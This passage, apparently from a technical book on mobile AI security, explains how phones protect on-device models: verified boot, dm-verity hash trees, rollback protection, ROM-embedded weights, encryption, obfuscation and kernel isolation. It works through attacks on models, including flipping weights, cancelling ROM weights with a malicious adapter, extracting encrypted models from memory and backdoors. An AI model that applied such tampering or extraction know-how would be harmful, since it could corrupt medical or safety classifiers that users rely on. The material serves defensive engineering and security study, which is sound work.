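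The value of a check inside an app depends on what the attacker can change. Suppose the mole app downloads its model separately and an attacker on the network replaces the model. The code that checks the hash is in the signed package on the patient's phone, which this attacker can't change. If the package also contains the expected hash, the app will detect the replacement.

However, an attacker who can change the package can also remove the hash comparison or replace the expected hash with that of the altered model. MMGuard makes this harder because a repackaged app has a different signature and so derives the wrong key. But the genuine app has to derive the right key every time it starts, even on a phone that the attacker owns. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can analyse the code that derives the key, modify it or observe it while it runs. They describe no attack that defeated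 MMGuard, so the effort required is unknown. Similarly, the 34 apps that resisted *DeepPayload* stopped an automatic tool, which does not show whether they would stop a person who worked on one of them for a week.

More checks in the app would have the same weakness, since an attacker who can edit the package can edit them all. A stronger check has to run in code the attacker can't change. For example, an ordinary app can't remove a check that the operating system makes before the app starts. An attacker who altered the operating system could remove that check, but verified boot is meant to prevent such alterations.

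## Building the model into the system software or the chip

Phone makers can put the model, or the code that checks it, somewhere harder to reach than an app's package. People often call this "embedded in the SoC", but the phrase can refer to five different arrangements, which stop different attackers.

### Five meanings of "embedded in the SoC"

In the loosest sense of building a model into the chip, the model is a file inside an ordinary app and only runs on the NPU, as in the mole app. The weights are in the app's storage, where an attacker can alter them as easily as if the model ran on the main processor.

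The model can also be part of the system software, either as a file in the system image (the read-only copy of the operating system that the maker installs) or as a file managed by a system service such as AICore. Makers can also encrypt the model file with a key stored in the chip, or load the model only into a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. In the strictest sense of hardware embedding, the weights are built into the chip's circuits as read-only memory (ROM).

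| Arrangement | Who can change the weights | How an update arrives | Attacker it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| File in an app that runs on the NPU | The developer, and anyone who controls the phone | With a new version of the app, or as a separate download | Other ordinary apps |
| File in the system image, or managed by a system service | The holder of the signing key, and an owner who can install other system software | With a system update, or as a download by the service | Ordinary apps and, for the system image, malware that tries to survive a restart |
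| File encrypted under a key in the chip | Software that is allowed to use the key | As a new encrypted file | Someone who copies the phone's storage |
| Model loaded only into a TEE | The TEE's own software and whoever signs it | As a package that the TEE accepts | Someone who controls the OS kernel while the model runs |
| Weights in ROM on the chip | Nobody, once the chip exists | With a new chip | Anyone who wants to change those weights, including someone who controls the OS kernel |

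A maker can combine these arrangements, for example by encrypting a file in the system image. Encryption alone mainly prevents copying. Huang and colleagues warn that untrusted software may be able to see and alter the decrypted weights if the phone fails to keep programs apart. They argue that protection must cover every form the model takes on the phone, including the stored file, the loaded copy and any converted version.

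### How verified boot checks the system software

Verified boot uses digital signatures to protect models in the system image. The maker signs its software with a private key that it keeps secret, and the phone contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the first part of the chain on an iPhone. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes Android's source code and technical documents, describes a similar chain in *Android Verified Boot 2.0*. In both cases, each piece of software checks the next:

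1. When the user switches the phone on, the processor runs code from ROM that the manufacturer put in the chip. This boot ROM is the root of trust, meaning that later checks rely on it and nothing else checks it. On an iPhone it contains Apple's public key.
2. The boot ROM checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid. Some Android phones have several bootloaders, each of which checks the next.
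3. The bootloader checks the OS kernel. On Android it reads a small signed record, named VBMeta, that contains the correct hash of the boot partition, the section of storage that holds the kernel. It then computes the partition's actual hash and compares the two.
4. The kernel checks the rest of the system software as the phone reads it. VBMeta contains one hash for each of the large partitions, and the kernel uses these to check any part of them.

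An iPhone that finds an invalid bootloader or kernel won't start normally, and the user has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings. Apple's security processor, the Secure Enclave, checks its own software separately. Apple's description of the chain ends with the kernel, so it doesn't explain how an iPhone checks the files of its built-in language model. Android's documents explain the fourth step in detail.

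### One altered byte in a 3 GiB model

A part of the kernel named dm-verity uses a hash tree to check the system partition in small blocks. The partition is so large that checking all of it at every start would take a long time and use much of the battery, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity*.

Suppose the system image contains a 3 GiB language model. The real hash tree covers the whole partition, but the part covering the model is enough to show how it works. The maker divides the model into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and computes a 32-byte hash of each with SHA-256, a standard hash function. One block holds 128 hashes (4,096 / 32). The maker packs the hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats until a single block remains.

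| Layer | Calculation | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model data | 3 GiB / 4 KiB | 786,432 |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 786,432 / 128 | 6,144 |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 6,144 / 128 | 48 |
| Top block | 48 hashes fit in one block | 1 |

The hash of the top block is the root hash, which is 32 bytes long and goes into the signed VBMeta record. The three layers of hashes contain 6,193 blocks, or about 24 MiB, which adds 0.8% to the size of the model.

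Suppose an attacker changes one byte of one weight, in data block 500,000 (counting from zero). When the phone next reads that block, dm-verity computes its hash and detects that it doesn't match the stored one, which is entry 32 in block 3,906 of the layer above.

The attacker could also replace the stored hash, but that changes block 3,906, whose own hash is entry 66 in block 30 of the next layer. If the attacker corrects that entry, block 30 no longer matches entry 30 of the top block. Correcting the top block changes the root hash, and the attacker can't sign a new root hash without the maker's private key. Otherwise, the attacker would have to find a different block with the same SHA-256 hash, which would mean breaking the hash function.

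On Android 7.0 and later, the system image can include error-correcting data, which may let the phone repair a damaged block. If it can't, a phone with the recommended settings restarts. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* specifies that the phone then shows a red warning that it is corrupt, and switches off if nobody responds within 30 seconds. If the user continues, any program that tries to read the damaged block gets an error instead of the data.

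The altered weight therefore never reaches the NPU, but the model may stop working, which can be as harmful for an image filter as a wrong answer.

dm-verity checks a block only as it moves from storage into memory. An attacker who controls the OS kernel can change the same byte in memory after dm-verity has verified block 500,000. The attacker can also interfere with dm-verity itself, because it is part of the kernel.

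Verified boot still limits this attacker. The change in memory disappears when the phone restarts, because the phone loads an approved kernel and reads the weights from the system image again. The attacker has to break in again after every restart to keep the altered model running. Android's developers describe dm-verity as a defence against persistent rootkits, malicious programs that keep control of a phone and hide from detection software. The hash tree is good evidence for premise 1 for models in the system image, but it doesn't support premise 2.

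### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 42 of a phone's system has a serious flaw and version 43 fixes it. Both versions have valid signatures. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes how an attacker with temporary control of the kernel could install the older version, restart the phone, and use the flaw to gain permanent control.

Rollback protection prevents this. Each VBMeta record contains a rollback index, a number that the maker raises when it fixes security flaws. The phone keeps the highest index it has accepted in tamper-evident storage, so it can detect any change the operating system makes to it. It refuses to start any system with a lower index. If the stored index is 43, the phone rejects a system with index 42 even if its signature is valid. An Android phone with two copies of the system raises the stored index only after the new version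 has started successfully, so that it can return to the old one if an update fails.

The protection works only if the maker raises the index. Android's build tools set the index to zero unless the maker chooses another value, and if every version has index zero, the phone will accept any of them. Makers raise the index because of security flaws, so they may not raise it when an update only improves a model. If an update replaced a model that missed some melanomas but left the index unchanged, an attacker could restore that model by reinstalling the old system. The attacker would need a way to install system software, but wouldn't have to forge anything.

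### What unlocking the bootloader changes

Owners of some Android phones can turn off these checks by unlocking the bootloader. The maker decides whether a phone model allows this, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader*. A locked phone won't start system software that fails verification, but an unlocked phone will, regardless of who signed the software or what its rollback index is.

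The owner of an unlocked phone can therefore install a system image with an altered model. HMD, for example, wants its image filter to resist tampering by the person who carries the phone. Verified boot helps with this only if the maker also prevents that person from unlocking the bootloader.

Unlocking is less useful to someone who secretly tampers with another person's phone. They have to confirm the change on the phone itself, which then deletes the owner's data and resets the stored rollback indexes to zero. After that, the phone shows an orange screen at every start, with a warning that "software integrity cannot be guaranteed". If a dishonest repairer returned a phone in this state, the owner would find their photographs gone, but might keep using the phone if they didn't understand the warning.

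Phones can also let owners use verified boot with their own key, as the Android Open Source Project's *Device state* says Google's Pixel phones do. The owner installs a public key while the phone is unlocked and then locks the phone again, which deletes the data a second time. The phone then accepts system software signed with either the maker's key or the owner's. When it starts the owner's software, it displays a yellow warning and the first eight digits of the key's hash. An owner who replaces the maker's system and its AI models can regain protection this way against later changes by other people.

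The e Foundation, which develops the Android variant /e/OS, recommends a similar procedure in *What is the bootloader?* It notes that some apps won't run on an unlocked phone, and that unlocking weakens the link between disk encryption and system integrity. A model that depends on this encryption may then be less secure. Samsung phones keep a permanent record by blowing an electronic fuse when they start system software that Samsung hasn't signed. Some of Samsung's own apps then stop working, even if the owner reinstalls the original system.

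### Models that arrive after purchase

Many of the models on a phone arrive after the customer buys it. The Android Open Source Project says verified boot covers code and data that are "part of the Android version being booted". A model that AICore downloads later isn't part of that version. The root hash can't cover it because the maker computed the hash when it built the system image.

Such a model can still be protected. Verified boot can check the code of a system service, and the service can then check the signature on each model it downloads. If the service checks a model only when it arrives, an attacker who later gains control of the OS kernel could alter the stored file, and the altered model would still be there after a restart. If the service also checks the model every time it loads it, it would reject the altered file once a restart had returned the phone to an approved kernel.

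Rollback protection has the same limit. The stored index records the version of the system, not of a model that arrived separately. AICore briefly keeps the old model after an update, so the phone contains two approved models and the service has to choose the right one.

Even a model shipped in the system image loses some protection if the phone compiles it for the NPU, because the phone has to save the compiled program outside the read-only image, where the root hash doesn't cover it.

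Android lets phone makers extend verified boot to models they update separately. *Android Verified Boot 2.0* allows a chained partition, which has its own hash tree and signing key. The main VBMeta record contains only the public half of that key. A maker could put a language model in such a partition and replace it without changing the rest of the system, and dm-verity would check every block as the phone read it. The maker could also let the model's supplier hold the signing key, but users would then have to trust the supplier to keep it safe. The maker could withdraw this permission later with a new VBMeta record.

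### Weights that are part of the circuit

When the weights are in ROM on the chip, they don't have to pass through main memory, so there is no copy there for an attacker to overwrite. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary ROM as a grid with a transistor at each crossing. A connected transistor represents a 1 and an unconnected one a 0, and the manufacturer fixes these connections when it makes the chip. If the bias of −3 in the simple mole classifier were stored this way, nobody could change it to −4 without making another chip.

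Taalas, a company in Toronto, has built a chip that works on this principle. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, and Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* reports that it produces 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user. Taalas designed the chip for speed and low cost, not protection against tampering. The chip stores the weights in only 3 or 6 bits each, which Bajic admits makes the answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a graphics processor. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the HC1 can't run any other model.

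People use the HC1 over the internet, through a chatbot and a programming interface. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes the HC1 as a test chip and reports that the chip company AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. A later Russian report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), says AMD has completed the purchase and plans to use the technology alongside its Instinct accelerators, in systems that include server racks. AMD hasn't said when such products will go on sale, and the announced plans don't include phones.

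The main obstacle to putting a language model in a phone's ROM is chip size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *BitROM* that earlier designs would need more than 1,000 cm² of silicon for LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights. That is nearly a thousand times the area of the A17 Pro, a complete iPhone SoC of 103 mm². ROMA needs far less because it stores an 8-billion-weight model at 2 bits per weight and uses a more compact form of ROM. However, its 503.7 mm² is still almost five times the area of the A17 Pro, and it would draw 33.1 watts.

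*TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that comes closer to fitting in a phone. It holds a model with 2 billion weights, each −1, 0 or +1. The circuit stores each weight as two bits and needs no logic to store a zero bit, which saves a great deal of space because about 70% of the bits are zeros. The accelerator draws 5.33 watts. At 56.9 mm², it would still be more than half the size of the A17 Pro, and it would hold only one small model. The figures for ROMA and TOM come from chip-design software and simulation, not from finished chips. No phone maker appears to have announced a phone with a language model in ROM.

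### Correcting a model that can't change

If a phone used such a chip, an attacker who controlled the OS kernel couldn't alter the weights, even in memory, which is a stronger guarantee than verified boot gives. The attacker could still change the photograph before it reaches the model or replace the model's answer afterward, because both pass through ordinary software.

The same guarantee makes faults permanent. If researchers found that the model in ROM missed melanomas on dark skin, or that its supplier had hidden a backdoor in it, no software update could correct the weights. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new model into a chip, and phone owners would then have to replace the old chip, in practice by buying another phone. Boot ROM involves the same trade-off, since its maker can't fix a flaw in chips already sold, but a language model has billions of weights whose effects nobody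 fully understands.

Wang and colleagues argue that the basic models are now stable, because training already uses nearly all the available data, and that their weights will need updating only every few years. This argument is weak for phones, since heise online already considered Llama 3.1, released in mid-2024, quite old when Taalas presented the HC1 in February 2026. Guan and colleagues expect new weights with each generation of hardware, perhaps every year, but many people keep a phone for longer than that. Neither argument covers a fault discovered a week after the phone goes on sale.

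For this reason, the designs also include weights that can change. TOM, ROMA, BitROM and the HC1 all support low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust the model's results. If W is a matrix of weights in ROM and x is the input, the chip computes

h = Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are the adapter's two much smaller matrices. TOM and ROMA keep A and B in writable memory on the chip. Guan and colleagues intend the adapters partly for correcting errors in the model and defects from manufacturing.

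An adapter can corrupt a model as well as correct it, even though the weights in ROM stay the same. In the mole classifier, the ROM would compute 4x₁ + 3x₂, so W = (4, 3). An attacker could load an adapter with A = (4, 3) and B = −1, which adds −(4x₁ + 3x₂). The two parts cancel, so the score is −3 for every photograph and the app reports every mole as harmless. In a large model, a small adapter can't cancel a whole matrix like this, but it can still change the model's behaviour considerably, which is why developers use adapters.

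The adapter's memory is empty when the phone starts, so the phone must load the adapter from a file. A maker could put this file in the system image, where verified boot would protect it from changes in storage. But the file would pass through software that the OS kernel controls before it reached the chip, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could alter the adapter on the way.

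## Keeping the model and the kernel code secret

According to Premise 2, attackers can't take control of the OS kernel or the accelerator because the phone restricts access to them and because outsiders don't know their code. Developers rely on similar secrecy when they encrypt a model, since an attacker who can't read the weights will find it harder to choose which ones to change.

Secrecy limits who can read something, but limiting who can use or change it requires access control. For example, a phone's owner can replace an encrypted model file inside an app even though its contents are secret. Android's source code is protected against change despite being public.

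### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs included among his rules for military ciphers that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and usually state it more broadly, as the rule that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

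A key is short and quick to replace if stolen, but a design is the same in every device, so one captured device reveals it and replacing it means changing all of them. A phone maker that relies on a secret driver gives a copy of that driver to every customer. Verified boot follows Kerckhoffs's principle much better, because attackers can know all of its code and still lack the maker's private key.

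The principle doesn't require companies to publish everything, and secrecy has benefits. It stops people who have only ordinary tools and little patience, and it may persuade a skilled attacker to choose an easier target. It also delays those who persist. If an analyst needs 100 days to understand a closed driver and the maker replaces the driver every 120 days, the analyst has 20 days to use what they have learned. However, a new version usually keeps most of the old code, so the analyst wouldn't have to start from nothing. The delay also ends for everyone else once somebody publishes the result or a tool.

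### How well apps have hidden their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from three app stores to measure how many developers tried to keep their models secret. It found machine-learning models in 1,468 of the apps. In 602 of these (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy them.

| App store | Apps collected | Apps with models | Share of those apps that encrypted models |
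|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |
| All three | 46,753 | 1,468 | 59% |

Most of the apps with models came from the two Chinese stores, where encryption was more common. On Google Play, about three quarters of the developers left their models unprotected.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether encryption worked. They chose 82 apps with encrypted models, started the machine-learning function in 29 of them, and copied a decrypted model out of memory in 18 of those. The paper gives this success rate as 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%. They couldn't start the function in some apps for reasons unrelated to model protection, such as needing a local bank account. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for all apps, but it shows that encryption often failed against a phone's owner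 with widely available tools.

More layers of encryption didn't necessarily help. One lending app encrypted each of its models, then encrypted the archive that held them. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that decrypted it. The researchers still found readable models in the memory of both apps.

The same encrypted model often appeared in many apps, because developers buy models from specialist suppliers. The 18 successes therefore affected 347 apps. A single model for liveness detection, which checks that a real person and not a photograph is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps. If an attacker reads one copy of such a model, it is no longer secret in any app that uses it. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) applies this reasoning to devices, arguing that an attacker who has studied the model on one device can use that knowledge to mislead models on others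 without opening them.

Sun and colleagues reported their findings to 12 companies, and five replied. One company was waiting for hardware that could protect its models. Another assumed that malicious users might eventually get some of the model's data but couldn't make practical use of it.

These results are now old, and later tests are smaller or measure something different. In 2025, while developing the watermarking tool THEMIS, Huang and colleagues tried Sun's method on several apps with encrypted models, and it failed on nearly half of the models. Some of the copied models lacked the description of inputs and outputs needed to run them. In other cases, the app's developer had used an unfamiliar decryption routine, and the copied memory didn't contain a valid model. THEMIS can often supply the missing descriptions, but Huang and colleagues couldn't list every decryption routine an app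 might use.

A failure rate of nearly half isn't very different from the 11 failures among Sun's 29 apps, and both samples are small, so they don't show that encrypted models have become safer since 2020. But both results support the best argument for secrecy, which is that a developer who departs from the standard methods can defeat an automatic tool. Huang and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that stealing models remains "far from trivial" for this reason.

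Another tool, DeMistify, has done better. It successfully ran 82.73% of the models it tried to reuse from mobile apps, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a study of how to recover models from compiled programs. This figure does not measure how well encryption held. All these studies examined models that came with ordinary apps, so they give little evidence about system models such as Gemini Nano.

### Why encryption at rest ends when the model runs

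Encryption at rest protects a file while it is stored. The phone encrypts the file with a key, and without that key its contents look like random numbers. This helps against someone who unpacks the app on a computer or copies the storage of a phone that is switched off.

The processor can't do useful arithmetic with numbers encrypted in the ordinary way. To score a mole, the simple classifier has to compute 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3. If encryption has turned the 4 into 217, multiplying 217 by the irregularity of the mole's outline gives a meaningless result. The app must therefore decrypt the weights before the runtime can use them, which leaves a readable copy in main memory. Anyone who controls the phone while that copy is there may be able to read it. Sun and colleagues found that some apps left the decrypted model in memory even after they had finished with it.

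Homomorphic encryption would avoid this problem by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer, but it takes so much extra computation that it's impractical for most models on phones. An app can avoid storing the model by downloading it each time it's needed, but *Breaking SafetyCore* points out that the model still has to be readable in memory when it runs.

Some developers add access control. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes apps that run the model only if a server has given the user a valid authorisation token. The server can reject untrusted phones, which encryption alone can't do. Once the server accepts a phone, however, the decrypted model on that phone is as exposed as any other.

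Encryption also doesn't necessarily prevent tampering. Suppose the mole app stores its bias of −3 as the eight bits 11111101 and encrypts the file with a stream cipher, which combines each bit of the file with a secret bit. An attacker who knows neither the bias nor the key can flip the first encrypted bit, which also flips the first decrypted bit. The app then reads the bias as 01111101, which is 125, and reports every mole as suspicious.

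Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag, a short value that software can calculate only with the key. If anyone changes the encrypted file, the tag no longer matches and the app can reject the file. But an attacker who takes the key from the app's memory can encrypt an altered model and calculate a valid tag for it. A signature doesn't have this weakness, because the phone needs only the public key to check it.

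Reading a model can also help an attacker who doesn't want to change it. *Breaking SafetyCore* reports that in 2025, researchers extracted the classifier from Google's SafetyCore and could then defeat it.

### Obfuscating the weights

A model has to be readable while it runs, so some developers try to make it hard to understand. Obfuscation changes a model's form without changing its outputs. An obfuscation tool can rename the operations, move the weights into program code and add operations that do nothing.

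In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) first tested how well such methods worked. They obfuscated ten models, including one for diagnosing skin cancer, and observed the models running. On average, they recovered 98.76% of the weights and distinguished real operations from decoys with 99.89% accuracy. The analysis took 5 to 20 minutes per model. Like encryption at rest, the obfuscation failed because the runtime had to restore the original weights before using them.

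Their own method, DynaMO, avoids restoring the weights. Suppose one operation multiplies its input by W₁ and a later one multiplies the result by W₂. DynaMO picks a number a, multiplies W₁ by a and divides W₂ by a. The result is the same:

(W₂ / a)(aW₁x) = W₂W₁x

For example, let W₁ = 4, W₂ = 0.5 and a = 0.25. The model on the phone then contains the weights 1 and 2. Both versions multiply the input by 2, but the numbers 4 and 0.5 never appear in memory. In a real model, DynaMO chooses many pairs of operations at random. Some of the operations it adds take part in the calculation, so an attacker can't simply remove them.

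The researchers' extraction tool recovered 52.52% of the weights against DynaMO, instead of 98.76%, and recognised only 0.5% of the added operations. Average memory use rose 28%, from 58.4 MB for the original models to 74.8 MB, although earlier obfuscation methods account for most of the increase. On an Arm phone, the models took about 1% longer to run.

The drop to 52.52% is less reassuring than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues counted a weight as recovered only if it differed from the original by less than 0.0001. In the example above, an attacker who copied the weights 1 and 2 would recover neither original weight but would still have a model that gives the same answers. Sun and colleagues made this objection to obfuscation in general, noting that it may stop an attacker from understanding a model but not from reusing it.

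It doesn't stop tampering either. If the attacker in the example changes the 2 to 0, the model's output is always zero, whatever the original weights were. Hiding the original values may help more against subtle changes such as backdoors, because the attacker has to work out what each weight does. The test also doesn't show how DynaMO would fare against a tool designed to defeat it. Its developers tried the tool they had built for earlier methods, but didn't test whether an attacker could learn about the model from its memory or processor use.

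*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) makes a stolen model nearly useless by keeping a small part of it out of the attacker's reach. The researchers altered 275 of the more than 11 million weights (about 0.002%) in ResNet-18, an image classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, fell to 10%, the same as random guessing. The phone stores the positions and original values of the altered weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where software corrects the errors while the model runs.

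A TEE on a phone may have only about 10 MB of memory for such applications, so the 275 weights that NNSplitter alters all have original values close to a single number, which it stores once. It also keeps the new values within the model's normal range so that the altered weights don't stand out. A second program learns by trial and error which groups of weights matter most to the model's accuracy.

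NNSplitter comes closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than DynaMO does, because the thief can know the method and nearly all the weights. Access control protects the small part that remains secret. But unless the developer prepares a different version of the model for each phone, every copy has the same secret, and one successful attack on a TEE would reveal it for all of them. The design assumes that the TEE can't leak the secret and that the thief has too little training data to repair the model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since rebuilt close copies of models that relied on related masking schemes.

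Even if attackers never learn the secret, NNSplitter doesn't protect the model's integrity. Most of the weights are still in ordinary memory, and the TEE corrects only the errors that the developer introduced. If someone who controls the OS kernel changes other weights, the TEE will apply its usual corrections but leave those changes in place.

### What closed drivers, firmware and compute kernels hide

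Companies can keep the source code for the NPU's driver, firmware and compute kernels secret. A closed driver hides how the OS kernel passes work to the NPU and checks the memory addresses an app supplies. Closed firmware hides the commands the NPU accepts and how it schedules work. Closed compute kernels hide how the chip maker arranges calculations to make them fast. An attacker who wants to control the phone would learn most from the driver and firmware, while a rival chip maker might be more interested in the compute kernels.

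All of this software has to be on the phone, usually as machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Machine code lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose, but it describes exactly what the software does. A disassembler translates it into readable instructions, and a decompiler tries to reconstruct something closer to the original source code. A company can encrypt firmware in storage, but the phone has to decrypt it before the NPU can run it. Unlike an app's model, the decrypted firmware may be in memory that the phone's owner can't read, in which case access control keeps it secret.

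Researchers have recovered a lot of information from closed code. Bryngelson's work, for example, revealed some of the design of Apple's NPU but did not change the access rules.

Sun and colleagues recovered all five of the models they tested that used Google's two open-source runtimes, and 11 of the 16 that used closed software from the Chinese company SenseTime, so on this rough comparison closed code may have helped a little. Openness can't be the only factor, because they recovered none of the three models that used NCNN, an open-source runtime from Tencent. They also recovered models in proprietary formats that they didn't know how to read.

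Some developers turn the whole model into program code, as CustomDLCoder does, so there is no separate model file to find. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* describes such programs as much harder to analyse than ordinary model files. But researchers have learned to reverse the process. REDLC, a tool covered in Huang and colleagues' survey, uses machine learning to identify the operations in a compiled program and reconstructs a model that an attacker can train further. *NeuroDeX* addresses the same problem.

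An attacker may not need to understand the code to find a flaw in it. Security researchers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means sending a program large numbers of malformed requests and watching for crashes. If a driver fails to check a memory address, fuzzing may reveal the mistake even if the source code is closed. Access to the source makes the cause easier to find, but keeping the driver secret protects it less than fixing the flaw would.

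### How AI lowers the cost of reading closed code

Reading decompiled code is slow mainly because the analyst has to work out what thousands of unnamed functions do. A language model can suggest names for them, explain what they appear to do and write small programs to test the explanation. It will make mistakes, but the analyst can check its suggestions against the running software, which is usually faster than working everything out by hand.

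The available evidence from 2026 concerns the next stage, when attackers turn a flaw into a working exploit. The New Indian Express reported in May 2026 that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had identified what it described as the first confirmed AI-assisted zero-day exploit in real attacks. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. The newspaper also reported that researchers at the security company Calif had used Anthropic's AI system Mythos to help develop a working exploit against the security protections of Apple's macOS within five days.

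Both cases come from a news report with few technical details. We don't know how long Calif's experts would have needed without Mythos, so although five days sounds fast, we can't tell how much time Mythos saved. Apple also publishes the source code of much of the macOS kernel, so the exploit may not have required reading much closed code. The cases make it plausible that AI reduces the effort needed to attack well-protected systems, but they don't measure how much faster anyone can now understand a secret NPU driver.

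Even a moderate improvement would matter, because the main benefit of secrecy is delay. In the earlier example, an analyst who needs 100 days to understand a driver has 20 days to use that knowledge before the maker replaces the driver. If AI tools reduced the work to 40 days, the analyst would have 80 days, four times as long. The tools would also make the work feasible for people who couldn't previously spend 100 days on it.

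AI threatens access control differently, by potentially helping attackers find flaws in the code that enforces it. Reading code faster doesn't help anyone forge a signature, and a correct rule about memory permissions is just as strong when the attacker understands it. Makers can use the same AI tools to find flaws first, and they have the advantage of having the full source code.

### Less review by outsiders

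Closing the code also slows down people who would report flaws instead of exploiting them. The New Indian Express reported that AI accelerators have flaws that malicious apps can use, and an independent researcher looking for more must first decompile the software. A criminal group or a spyware company may do that work because it expects to profit from what it finds, while a university researcher with only a few weeks may choose to study open software instead.

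Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it carefully. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was in the public source code for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. A company can hire outside experts to review closed code under a confidentiality agreement. The review can be thorough, but the public has to trust the company's choice of experts and its account of what they found.

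Keeping the weights secret creates a similar problem, because encryption meant to stop thieves can also block auditors, who need to see a model's structure and weights to check for an added branch or another sign of a backdoor. A developer can give an auditor the original model, but the auditor then needs a way to confirm that customers' phones contain the same one. Publishing a hash of the model would help the auditor do this without revealing the weights.

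In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues point out that a thief can also encrypt a stolen model before putting it into another app. The original developer then can't inspect the weights to prove the theft, but can still give the suspect app chosen inputs and check its answers for the watermark.

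## Restricting access to the kernel and the AI accelerator

Besides secrecy, premise 2 requires that attackers be unable to get into the OS kernel or the AI accelerator, however much they know about the code. Phones have several layers of protection that keep most programs out. But ordinary apps need the accelerator, so phone makers have to give them a way to send it work, and researchers have repeatedly used that route to take over the kernel.

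### How a phone keeps apps out of the kernel

Apps run at EL0 and the OS kernel at EL1, which is more privileged. For each app, the kernel keeps page tables, which list the pages of memory (usually 4 KiB each) that the app may use. The processor's memory-management unit (MMU) looks up every address in these tables. If a game tries to read a page that belongs to the kernel or to the mole app, the MMU blocks the access and the kernel normally shuts the game down.

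The game can still make a system call, a request for the kernel to do something for it, such as open a file. The kernel carries out the request with its own privileges. Apps could do almost nothing without system calls, so no phone can remove them. If the code that handles a request contains a mistake, the game may be able to make the kernel overwrite the wrong memory.

Android also gives each app its own user ID, and the kernel lets an app open only the files that its ID permits. This app sandbox stops a malicious game from replacing the model file in the mole app's private storage. The kernel enforces these limits, so the sandbox offers no protection against someone who controls the kernel.

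SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel, adds a further set of rules. Every program, file and device on the phone has a label, and a policy lists what programs with one label may do to objects with another. SELinux blocks everything that the policy doesn't list. Engineers call these rules mandatory because neither an app nor its user can relax them. They apply even to programs that run as root, the Linux administrator account. For example, an attacker who takes over a service that decodes photographs gets only the permissions that the policy gives that service.

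SELinux also stops ordinary apps from opening most devices, so they can't directly exploit bugs in those devices' drivers. But SELinux runs inside the kernel, so an attacker who gains control of the kernel can switch it off.

### Guarding the kernel's own code

Verified boot checks the kernel when the phone starts. Drivers that the kernel loads later normally come from storage that verified boot also covers, and the kernel can require a valid signature on each one. These checks stop attackers from installing their own drivers, but a driver from the phone's maker can have a valid signature and still be faulty.

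An attacker may use such a fault to change the kernel while it runs. To prevent this, the page tables mark the kernel's code as read-only. But the kernel normally controls those tables, so an attacker who can write to the kernel's memory could edit them to make a page of code writable and then replace the code.

Some phones put the page tables under the control of a more privileged layer, which on many Samsung phones is a hypervisor at EL2. The kernel can change a page table only through the hypervisor, which rejects any change that would make kernel code writable or let the kernel run new code. A small protected part of the iPhone's system software does similar work.

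This layer protects the kernel's code, but a model's weights are ordinary data belonging to an app or a service. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory could change the bias in the mole classifier from −3 to −4, and the hypervisor wouldn't block the change because it doesn't alter any kernel code or page table.

Phones also have protections that make mistakes harder to exploit. *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor* (Jheng, Ramdhan and Pan, 2025) lists more than ten on recent Android kernels. One places the kernel at an unpredictable address, so attackers have to find it first. Another stops the processor from running an app's code with the kernel's privileges. A third, memory tagging, gives each piece of memory a small tag and checks that the program using it has a matching tag. These protections turn many otherwise successful attacks into crashes, but they leave the mistakes in the code.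 Jheng and colleagues add that the protections work only if the maker applies them consistently to all its phone models.

### Memory access by the NPU

A phone maker can send all AI work through a system service such as AICore, so that only the service opens the NPU's driver and apps have fewer ways to reach the kernel. However, passing each request through another program takes time, and the service has to support whatever model a developer has built. Runtimes such as LiteRT load the chip maker's delegate inside the app, and on some phones the app then opens the NPU's driver directly.

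The NPU reads and writes main memory directly. The processor's MMU doesn't check these accesses, since they don't pass through the processor. Without another check, a command to write the NPU's scores over the kernel would succeed.

A separate unit, the input-output memory-management unit (IOMMU), can prevent this. Arm calls its version the system memory-management unit (SMMU). The IOMMU sits between the NPU and main memory and has its own page tables. A diagram in *Demystifying Linux NPU Subsystem* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) shows the usual arrangement, in which the processor reaches a buffer through its MMU and the NPU reaches the same buffer through the IOMMU.

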